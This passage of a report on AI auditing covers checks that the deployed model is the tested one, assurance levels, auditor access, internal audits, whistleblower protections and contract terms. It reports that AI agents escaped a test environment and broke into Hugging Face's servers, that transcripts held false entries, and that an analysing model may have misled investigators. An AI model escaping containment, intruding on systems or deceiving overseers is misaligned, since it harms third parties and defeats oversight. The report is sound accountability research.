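### Whether the tested model is the deployed one

An audit's findings apply to the system the public uses only if the company deploys the version the auditor tested. A company might change its system after the audit for ordinary reasons, such as cutting costs, or it might deliberately show the auditor a better version than the one it deploys. Brundage and colleagues stress that a system can change without any change to its model. New instructions, looser filters or an added tool can make the same model behave differently.

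*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of detecting a swapped model from outside. Asking the model what it is worked poorly, because models could usually name their family and developer but not their size or version, and a provider's hidden instructions could make them give a false name. In earlier work, software had told different models apart by their writing with about 98 per cent accuracy. When Cai and colleagues used this method to distinguish original models from their compressed versions, accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

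Comparing many outputs statistically worked in some cases, but was less effective when the provider used the substitute for only some queries. A provider may also recognise a well-known test and treat it differently from ordinary traffic. Cai and colleagues found that the model's probabilities for each word gave stronger evidence than the text. In March 2025, however, four of the 11 providers they surveyed did not reveal these probabilities, so the check depends on what the provider chooses to show.

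Outside tests can also flag an honest company as dishonest. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents, which are AI systems that read, write and run software. They set up honest services running the same model in nine legitimate configurations and checked them with six existing methods. Every method flagged an honest service as dishonest in at least one configuration, and three flagged every service that had only switched off the model's reasoning mode.

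The error was comparing every service with a single reference configuration. Lu and colleagues wrongly accused 68.6 per cent of the honest services when they used their own evidence this way, but only 1.4 per cent when they compared the same evidence with all nine configurations. Quadrupling the amount of testing against a single reference raised the average rate of false accusations from 23.7 to 37.0 per cent across six settings with open models, because the test became better at detecting differences that did not matter.

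Their solution is to list the permitted configurations in advance and check whether any single one explains all the evidence. This requires a list that both sides accept and a genuine copy of the model for comparison. For a closed model, the comparison comes from the developer's own service, so the method could catch a reseller that substitutes a cheaper model but cannot independently establish what the developer itself is running.

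Secure hardware offers firmer proof. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) use a sealed area of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot look into or alter. The company loads its model weights and the auditor loads the tests, both encrypted so that neither side sees what the other has loaded. The hardware runs the tests and signs a record linking the score to digital fingerprints of the model and the tests. Members of the public who later use the model inside similar hardware receive proof that its fingerprint matches the one in the record.

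The prototype worked, but on a small, compressed model. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (chunks of text that a model processes), compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor, and was about 100 times slower. Schnabl and colleagues expect newer hardware to reduce the extra cost to as little as five times. Everyone must also trust the hardware's manufacturer. The fingerprint proves only that the model is the same one, so a poor set of tests would still produce a poor audit.

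### Four levels of assurance

Most readers of an audit report cannot judge all this for themselves, so Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels to help them. Each level adds access, time and independent checking to the one below.

| Level | Typical length | Main access | What auditors can detect | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with word probabilities; some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that are hard to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
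| 2: moderate | Months | Grey-box access; internal documents; some training data; interviews across the company | Careless safety practices; cherry-picked test results | Problems in systems they did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
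| 4: very high | Continuous | Several audit teams with full access; hardware checks; short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

A level-one auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A level-two auditor could repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that staff followed the release procedure. Auditors also begin checking at level two that the model they audited is the one deployed. Without that check, a level-one finding could be correct for the audited model but not for the one customers are using.

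Level three already gives auditors complete access to the models. Level four mostly adds checks on whether the company's evidence is genuine, such as tamper-evident logs and rewards for whistleblowers who report hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues compare this level to verifying an arms-control treaty. They have in mind agreements such as one between the United States and China on basic AI safety standards, where each side would expect the other to cheat if it could.

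Brundage and colleagues estimated, with very high uncertainty, that a level-one audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level-two audit $1 million or more, while levels three and four could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they forecast that level two could be ready by the middle of that year, and that level three might follow in early 2027 and level four in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

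The scale would make audit reports easier to compare, but it is based on expert judgement and precedents from other industries. Nobody has measured how often auditors at each level catch a planted problem. The scale also assigns a single level to the whole audit, which may cover many questions. Evidence from Goyal and colleagues suggests that an auditor who sees only outputs could give a firm answer about a fairness gap but a nearly worthless one about tampering. A report would be more useful if it stated the auditor's confidence in each finding as well as the overall level.

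### Why companies refuse access and how auditors could protect their secrets

Companies refuse access mainly to protect trade secrets, privacy and security. An auditor who sees how a company trained its model could pass the method to a competitor, even by accident, since the same auditors may work for several developers. Training data and records of conversations may contain personal information. An auditor may also learn how to get round a model's safeguards, and that knowledge would be dangerous if it reached someone who wanted to misuse the model.

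Some of these risks arise even without full access. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators who receive word probabilities may be able to work out details of a model's size and design. Black-box access also carries some risk, since Goyal and colleagues note that researchers have extracted training data from models through ordinary queries, but companies already accept that risk from their customers.

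Auditors can test a model without copying it by running their tests on the company's servers, where the weights stay. Casper and colleagues describe a variant in which the auditor develops the tests on a mock model and mock data, and the company then runs them on the real ones. However, some results that look harmless might, in combination, allow someone to reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling disputes when a company objects to a particular request.

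Companies can also give auditors access through secure on-site review. The company provides a room, monitored computers and temporary accounts that expire, and the auditors take away their findings but none of the underlying material. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, visit nuclear facilities. Companies negotiating mergers also share sensitive information, often only with a "clean team" whose members take no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. An AI audit could similarly have one group examine the weights and another the safety records, so that few people see everything.

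Confidentiality agreements and professional penalties would support these measures. Casper and colleagues argue that with such rules an auditor need not be more likely to leak information than an employee. They add that employees may even be the greater risk, because AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another and the researchers take their knowledge with them.

The precautions take up staff time, which is scarce when a company is preparing to release a model. Charnock and colleagues recommend using standard procedures to shorten negotiations and having one staff member coordinate the audit. They also count time as a form of access. Two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so little time, auditors may be unable to use deeper access even if the company offers it.

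Auditors also need to keep their tests secret. If a company can watch the tests, it may adjust its model to pass them, and the auditor can't rely on them again. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing and proposed arrangements don't sufficiently protect both sides' privacy, and that people have especially neglected the evaluator's. Secure hardware could in principle protect both. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tested such a system with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, though only on small models that were not in public use.

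Most of the stated objections therefore have workable answers, at least for on-site review, which needs no new technology. Casper and colleagues mention another reason for reluctance, which a secure room cannot remove: a thorough audit might expose poor performance or careless management and lead to bad publicity or a lawsuit.

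## Internal audits and what employees can safely say

A company that keeps outside auditors away from its systems can still have its own staff audit them. Employees don't need a secure room, and they can see things an outsider might not know to ask for. Raji and colleagues, nearly all of whom worked at Google, point to training data and intermediate versions of a model, which companies often protect as trade secrets. An insider may also know which tests a team ran but left out of its report, or which engineer argued against a launch.

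Internal auditors can also start earlier than external auditors, who tend to examine a product after its release, when it may already have harmed people. Internal auditors can work alongside the developers and give managers a reason to abandon a product before anyone uses it.

How freely internal auditors can work depends largely on whom they report to in the company. In internal financial audits, according to Raji and colleagues, the auditors typically have unrestricted access to people and records, and the head of internal audit decides how much evidence they need. An AI ethics team may lack this access and authority. If it reports to the executive in charge of the product, that executive can narrow the audit or launch the product regardless of what the team finds.

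Deadlines are another constraint. Raji and colleagues describe auditing as necessarily slow and boring, which suits few AI companies. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) recounts a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed safety testing of its GPT-4 Omni model to meet a May release date, despite employees' concerns about the timing. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

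Employees also owe their employer confidentiality, and company lawyers may advise them not to put a suspected problem in writing, because a court could order the company to give the document to someone suing it. Some companies have lawyers commission the audit, since US law generally protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. This protection does not cover the facts themselves. Most internal audits are not published, and when lawyers commission one, the auditors' frank opinion of the facts may not even reach the rest of the company.

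### The 2020 framework

By the time Raji and colleagues published their framework for internal audits, at least 63 public and private initiatives had issued ethical principles for AI, but the industry had no proven way to apply them. Much current practice resembles the framework, which has five stages: scoping, mapping, artefact collection, testing and reflection. Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with an invented consultancy that has two clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles, and the other wants a tool to screen for child abuse.

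In the scoping stage, the auditors establish what the system is for, which of the company's principles apply and whom it might harm. They then write an ethical review and a social impact assessment, but barely examine the system itself. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups to take part in the review, because developers may not notice their own assumptions.

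In the mapping stage, the auditors find out who built which part of the system and interview them. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering in which a team lists the ways a product could fail and the consequences of each, so that the team can test the worst failures first. A false alarm from the child abuse tool could separate a family that might have recovered, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead. The photo booth could do less obvious harm, because it might never photograph autistic customers or people from cultures with different customs about smiling.

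Artefacts are the records developers leave behind. They include model cards, which summarise a model's performance and intended uses, and datasheets, which describe a dataset. The datasheet for the photo booth's training pictures shows a fairly even balance of men and women, but about 78 per cent of the people are 45 or younger, so the auditors would know to test the booth on older faces. If records are missing, internal auditors can sometimes make the product team write them, which few outsiders can do.

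The auditors then test the system for the risks they have identified, partly by trying to make it fail. In the reflection stage, they compare the results with the company's principles, draw up a plan to reduce the remaining risks and write a summary report.

This process begins only after somebody has decided to audit a particular product. Raji and colleagues deliberately leave that decision out of the framework, although it largely determines what the audit covers. A company could carefully take the photo booth through all five stages and never audit the child abuse tool.

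### AstraZeneca's audit

*Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) describes an audit of AstraZeneca's use of AI against the company's own principles. Mökander followed the pharmaceutical company for 12 months. A professional services firm carried out the audit in late 2021, so it was formally external, but AstraZeneca's internal audit department coordinated it, and its intended readers were the company's own decision-makers.

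The auditors looked at how the company as a whole governed AI, then at selected projects in more depth. They interviewed staff and read sample documents, but did not examine source code, datasets or model outputs. Some employees found this odd, and one said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

The researchers joined weekly meetings and interviewed 18 people. They concluded that the main difficulties were organisational. The first was setting the scope, because AstraZeneca had trouble deciding which of its systems counted as AI. One manager insisted that the team had no AI projects, only large-scale analytics. Internal auditors worried that a narrow definition would leave risks unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would add bureaucracy to methods they had used safely for years.

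The company settled on a list of examples. An ordinary statistical test during data analysis was outside the rules, but an automated test that assigned patients to different arms of a clinical trial was inside them. The list helped staff classify their own projects, but it did not produce a complete inventory of the company's AI systems. Without one, the auditors depended on the business to identify and select the projects to examine. This could affect the result even if everyone acted in good faith, because managers are more likely to think of projects that are well documented and going well.

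Standards also varied across the company, which employed more than 76,000 people and let each business area set up its own AI governance. Researchers who worked with patients tended to think of risk as harm to patients, while commercial staff thought of money and contracts. As a result, two departments could both report that they had dealt with their "high-risk" systems but mean different things by the term.

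AstraZeneca spent more than six months writing its principles and another year spreading them through the business. When the audit took place, staff in parts of the company still had not heard of the document explaining the principles.

The last obstacle was measuring outcomes. The auditors asked staff open questions about how they had built a system and what evidence would show that it was fair, because yes-or-no checklists can turn an audit into box-ticking. These discussions were useful, but the auditors could not tell from them whether AstraZeneca's systems were becoming fairer. Mökander and Floridi did not measure this either, and they acknowledge that an audit with no technical element cannot verify how a system affects people over time.

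Although the audit was fairly light, it took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of work. It prompted managers to discuss the principles with their teams and encouraged business areas to set up procedures they might otherwise have put off. One employee worried that preparing for the audit was becoming an end in itself.

### When a supplier refuses

AstraZeneca's auditors asked how staff had collected and cleaned the data behind each AI system. When the system came from a supplier, the staff did not always know, and AstraZeneca could not agree to the audit on the supplier's behalf. One employee had tried to get the training data from an outside partner, failed, and told the auditors to ask the partner themselves.

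In the hiring example, a company that had bought its screening tool could still give the auditor a log of the tool's decisions. But if the supplier kept the scoring secret, the company could not remove the extra points for unbroken employment, even if it wanted to. It could only complain to the supplier, adjust the pass mark or stop using the tool.

Research on auditing has paid little attention to this problem. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) screened 4,259 documents for audits that look beyond the model to how the parts of an AI system interact with each other or with the people and organisations around them. They found 58, nearly 75 per cent of which used an internal approach. Only about a quarter discussed explicit involvement by vendors, who helped to supply evidence but did not lead the audit. Companies that make models rarely worked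 with those that build on them to trace a system through its whole supply chain.

Davis and colleagues suggest that so many of the audits were internal because insiders had the necessary access. That is plausible, but about two-thirds of the documents proposed an audit method rather than applying an existing one, so the percentages reflect how researchers design audits more than how companies conduct them. The database searches also date from November 2024.

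A small customer has little leverage over a large supplier. Davis and colleagues mention Belo, an Argentine financial start-up that lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning and could appeal only through an online form. A company in that position is unlikely to persuade a model developer to open its training records to an auditor. Larger customers can do more, especially before they sign a contract. Mökander and Floridi recommend adding ethical criteria to purchasing decisions and holding bought systems to the same requirements as those built in-house. They warn that a company may otherwise outsource its riskiest projects, whether or not it means to avoid scrutiny.

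### Whether a friendlier audit brings out more

Mökander and Floridi argue for audits in which the auditor and the company work together to improve future systems and hold people accountable without blaming them. Staff have more reason to mention mistakes when they expect help rather than punishment. At AstraZeneca, the most productive moments came when the company's experts and the auditors debated how to measure the properties of particular models. One auditor said that listening to the answers and following up on them was more informative than working through a prepared list of questions.

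This is reasonable evidence that cooperation improves a conversation, but it does not show that staff disclosed more than they would have in a stricter audit. There was no stricter audit for comparison, and without tests of the systems, nobody could check what the staff had left out.

Raji and colleagues cite international surveys on tax audits, which found that a fixed and well-vetted procedure was one of the best ways to persuade companies to respect the results and pay what they owed. Tax authorities can impose penalties, so companies may cooperate even with an audit that has serious consequences if they think the process is fair.

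In a hypothetical case, a manager knows of a fault, and repairing it would delay a product, a personal loss to the manager of 10 units. Admitting the fault also brings a punishment of 40, so the total loss from honesty is 50. Hiding it brings no loss unless the auditors find it, in which case the total loss is 100. A purely self-interested manager will hide the fault if the chance of discovery is below 50 per cent.

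If the company stops punishing people who admit faults, a manager who admits one loses only 10, and hiding it is the better choice only if the chance of discovery is below 10 per cent. That is a large improvement, but a manager still does better by hiding the fault if the auditors have only a 5 per cent chance of finding it. If the company also stops punishing concealment, a manager who hides a fault risks only the delay that admitting it would have caused anyway, so hiding it is the better choice whenever discovery is uncertain.

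Real employees also have consciences and professional pride, and many would report the fault whatever the consequences for them. For the others, a non-punitive audit probably works best if it exempts honest mistakes from punishment but not concealment, and if the auditors can run their own tests. If auditors rely entirely on interviews and documents, employees have little reason to fear being caught hiding a fault.

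### Interviews, documents and fear of reprisal

Even auditors with full access to a model need employees to tell them why the company chose one test over another, or what happened after somebody raised an objection. An employee who is afraid of losing their job can mislead auditors without lying. For example, an engineer who is asked whether the testing was adequate could truthfully say that the team completed every required test, without mentioning that a manager had shortened the list the week before. If only three people knew about the change, a promise of anonymity would do little to reassure the engineer.

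Fear also affects what employees write down. Those who have seen a colleague get into trouble over an email may raise their next concern in person or keep it to themselves. An auditor who later reads the files will find no sign of disagreement and may conclude that there was none.

Auditors can interview employees without their managers present, ask several of them the same question and compare the answers with computer logs. Mökander and Floridi took notes at AstraZeneca instead of recording the interviews, partly to put people at ease. These precautions do not stop an employer from punishing someone it suspects of saying too much.

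### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 shows how hard it can be for employees to know what they may say to an outside auditor. In July, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. They were Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on it, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager.

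*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) adds that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct involving several violations. The company did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

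In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they never believed that their dealings with outsiders went beyond what their jobs required. Korbak said separately that OpenAI had told him orally, not in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. He says that senior colleagues knew about this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

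Wang's case concerned an executive's email account. She says OpenAI gave her access to it for recruiting, that she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, and that the department did not. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and, by her account, told the executive within minutes.

Later reports described another possible reason for the dismissals. Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026) states that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that the company suspected them of leaking model designs. The researchers deny sharing confidential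 information with anyone outside OpenAI or being the source of a press article about one of its models.

The two accounts are partly compatible, since OpenAI could have had no objection to Korbak talking to METR and still have objected to how he did it. They disagree mainly over whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, while Korbak and colleagues say that the investigation had no precedent and that the company was writing its policies as it went along. OpenAI has not said publicly what information it believes the three mishandled or which rules it believes they broke. If the messages have disappeared, it may be impossible to establish exactly what they contained.

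Twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI on 29 October to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. Citing the New York Times, they wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. If that is accurate, the employees spoke frankly to the right people without effect, so an auditor would need to ask both whether employees gave warnings and what managers did with them.

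Korbak and colleagues say the dismissals have made their former coworkers at OpenAI afraid to speak. The researchers are hardly neutral, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. Still, the dismissals probably had some such effect whichever account of them is right, because employees who do not know why their colleagues lost their jobs cannot tell which conversations with an auditor are safe. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how its staff may work with outside safety organisations. Clear written rules would also help the company protect its real secrets and justify dismissing someone who broke the rules.

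### What whistleblower laws protect

Employees of AI companies were asking for better protection well before these dismissals. The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) describes an open letter asking companies to let staff raise concerns, internally and in public, without fear of retaliation. The following month, OpenAI whistleblowers said they had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. In the Office of Senator Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI*, senators noted that the company required its suppliers to have strict policies against retaliation and asked whether it followed the same practices.

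California has since passed a law specifically for developers of the most advanced models. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and may not use a contract to stop them from reporting it. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague in a similar role who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

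An outside auditor such as METR is not on that list. The act also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as harm on the scale of, for example, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so it would not protect someone who reported a biased hiring tool. Other laws cover some of the reports that the act leaves out. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, for instance, protects employees who oppose what they reasonably believe to be unlawful discrimination by their employer.

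These laws mostly protect people who report danger or law-breaking to a public authority or to their own managers. Ethical auditors are usually neither, and they often ask about conduct that is legal. An employee who tells an auditor that a lawful product treats some customers unfairly may have no protection except the employer's promise not to retaliate. The auditor can ask for that promise in the contract, but the company has to agree.

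## Who sets the questions and controls the report

An auditor's contract with a company can determine who carries out the audit, who pays for it, which questions the auditor may ask, how long the work lasts, what the auditor sees and what the company may remove from the report. It also settles how the company treats employees who talk. An auditor's hope of further work can affect the audit even if the contract never mentions it.

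At the invented hiring company, any of these terms could have led to a different report:

| Term | What the two sides might agree | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The company picks a firm that specialises in data security | The firm examines privacy thoroughly and bias superficially |
| Payment | The company pays half the fee once it has accepted the report | The auditor avoids findings that the company would reject |
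| Scope | The audit covers warehouse jobs only | The report misses the gap in engineering |
| Time | The auditor has two weeks | The auditor finds the gap but not its cause |
| Access | The company provides the tool's decisions but not its scoring method | The auditor never learns of the points for unbroken employment |
| Redaction | The company may remove confidential figures | The report says that women did "somewhat less well" and omits the ratio of 0.60 |
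| Future work | The company may renew the contract each year | The auditor saves a serious criticism for next year |

All of this can happen without anyone lying, and some of the terms are reasonable. A company may have a real trade secret to protect, and every audit has to end. But the terms reinforce one another. An auditor with only two weeks will probably accept whatever records the company has ready, so the audit may cover less than the contract allows.

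A public body can face the same limits. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards, but the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

Auditors who have the final say over their report may still depend on the company for data and for knowledge of what can be studied. Meta let outside academics study how Facebook and Instagram affected people during the 2020 US election. The academics took no pay from Meta and had final control over the text of their papers. However, Meta's staff handled the raw data and knew far better than the academics what the platforms recorded, and therefore what anyone could study. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the project's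 independent observer, called the arrangement "independence by permission" in *Science* in 2023. He thought the research was rigorous but did not recommend the arrangement as a model.

### The investigation at OpenAI

On 29 July 2026, OpenAI agreed to let two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher investigate, on its premises, its AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) includes the terms of the agreement along with the findings, so readers can see how the terms affected the work.

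The agreement allowed the investigators to ask seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test they were taking contributed to their behaviour. The first six closely matched METR's previously published ideas about what such an investigation should cover. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which is a sensible question, though the answer might also make the agents look less alarming.

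The agreement omitted three topics that METR had proposed: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how their training had produced the behaviour. The two sides also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The investigators could therefore say a lot about the agents but very little about whether OpenAI had been careless.

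OpenAI also set the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July. It said the period began when a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems and ended with the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The investigators found support for the end date in their data but had no authority to check the start date. OpenAI itself reported that related behaviour had begun during training in May and that agents went on compromising its own systems after 13 July, but the investigation covered neither.

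The original plan was two days on site. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. When they asked for more, OpenAI provided about 200. It had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, and the investigators could not tell how many relevant ones the search had missed. They wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions. OpenAI invited them back for two more days, and later for another two.

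To estimate what was missing from the transcripts, the investigators used a large collection of messages between the agents, which OpenAI had also given them. They picked messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. If the transcripts were complete, they should have been able to trace every message, but they could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

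OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, bringing the total to about 1,300. It selected them with a simple search similar to one the investigators had proposed. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact point where an agent had written them. They estimated that they now had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the main channel during the week of the incident.

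The extra data changed the report substantially. Until the third visit, the investigators did not know that some transcripts contained false entries and could not work out much of the order of events. OpenAI deserves credit for allowing the extra access, since it could have held them to the original two days. But the investigators could check the transcripts only because the company had also handed over another kind of record to compare them with. With transcripts alone, they might never have known how much information they were missing.

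They still had no access to the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and withdrawn it from its own researchers too. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask for each dataset. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. (OpenAI has since dismissed METR's technical contact for the investigation, for reasons the two sides dispute.)

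METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave the investigators free use of its models, worth about $400,000. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read in six days, so AI agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. OpenAI also limited how fast the investigators could use the model, although it raised the limit tenfold at their request. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the incident. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

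OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the scope and general terms of the work. It allowed the report to quote only 30 extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators marked the passages they had paraphrased and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, apart from what the report noted. OpenAI also commented on several drafts, and the investigators responded by correcting errors and changing the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Readers can see where an extract is missing but cannot tell what the original emphasis was.

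### How the hope of future access can soften a report

In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues admit that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies. They say they were aware that the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgements during drafting, editing and redaction. They nevertheless stand by their substantive claims and conclusions, and describe OpenAI as very forthcoming.

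An auditor can stand by every sentence of a report that is still gentler on the company than the evidence warrants. Suppose a company first provides a third of the relevant records, then provides the rest after two requests. The auditor could write "The company initially supplied only a third of the records" or "The company readily supplied further records at the auditor's request." Both sentences might be true, but they would leave readers with different opinions of the company.

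Softening a report can be defensible, because an evaluator who does so and is then invited to investigate five more incidents may tell the public more in total than one who is blunt once and never invited back. But the same argument applies to each later report, so an evaluator who accepts it may never write a blunt one.

METR had made a fuller admission of this kind in May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies could not veto the public report,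 but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor changes in response to their comments.

The companies could not decide the report's conclusions or wording, but METR made concessions to get them to take part. Any company that had not yet approved the use of its information could leave without the public finding out. METR disclosed redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it set a fairly high bar for objecting to them. It also avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the companies.

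Companies' right to withdraw silently could distort such a report even if METR wrote it freely. Suppose six companies join, and two withdraw because they dislike their private reports. The public would then read an accurate report on the four companies with less to hide, and might take it as representative of the whole industry. There is no evidence that any company withdrew from METR's pilot, but under its terms the public would not necessarily know if one had.

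METR also says it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Most careful writers would do the same. This would bias a report only if flattering claims were held to a lower standard, which is hard for outsiders to judge.

One reader of METR's post commented that an evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does. This is largely true while participation is voluntary, because a company can usually replace its evaluator or do without one, while an evaluator that several companies shut out has little left to evaluate. The company does lose some credibility, and may lose more now that several AI companies have publicly promised to give evaluators access. METR stands by the report's conclusions but agrees that the pilot could not provide robust accountability and that future assessments need clearer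 disclosure standards.

### Approval, redaction and the missing evidence

METR's terms have varied between projects. In June 2026, a month after the Frontier Risk Report, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. A right of approval is much stronger than a right of redaction, which lets a company remove a confidential figure but not change the conclusion drawn from it. A company with a right of approval can block publication until it is happy with the whole text. METR disclosed the arrangement at the top of the post, so readers could at least take it into account.

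A redaction right can still be powerful if most of the evidence is confidential. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the removed material. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

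Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but said they would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Some of the evidence is public, including scores on a group of benchmarks that had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, although other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Because that range is so wide, readers would particularly want to see the other evidence behind METR's estimate.

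To make the gaps visible, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. This helps because a report with unmarked cuts can look complete. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they cannot judge whether METR interpreted it correctly, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

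A committee of British MPs asked Anthropic on what basis it had redacted METR's report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's operations in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

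Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of how a company speeds up its research would be useful to its competitors. But nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check whether each redaction was necessary to protect such details. The two sides could ask a third party, bound to secrecy, to read the full report and confirm that the redactions were justified. The company would then no longer be the only judge of what had to stay secret, though the public still would not see the evidence.

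### Evaluators who work inside the company

METR's work at OpenAI and Anthropic was an early form of embedded evaluation, a practice that AI companies promised in September 2026 to expand. That month, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with Elon Musk, publicly supported embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the commitments but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings when making decisions.

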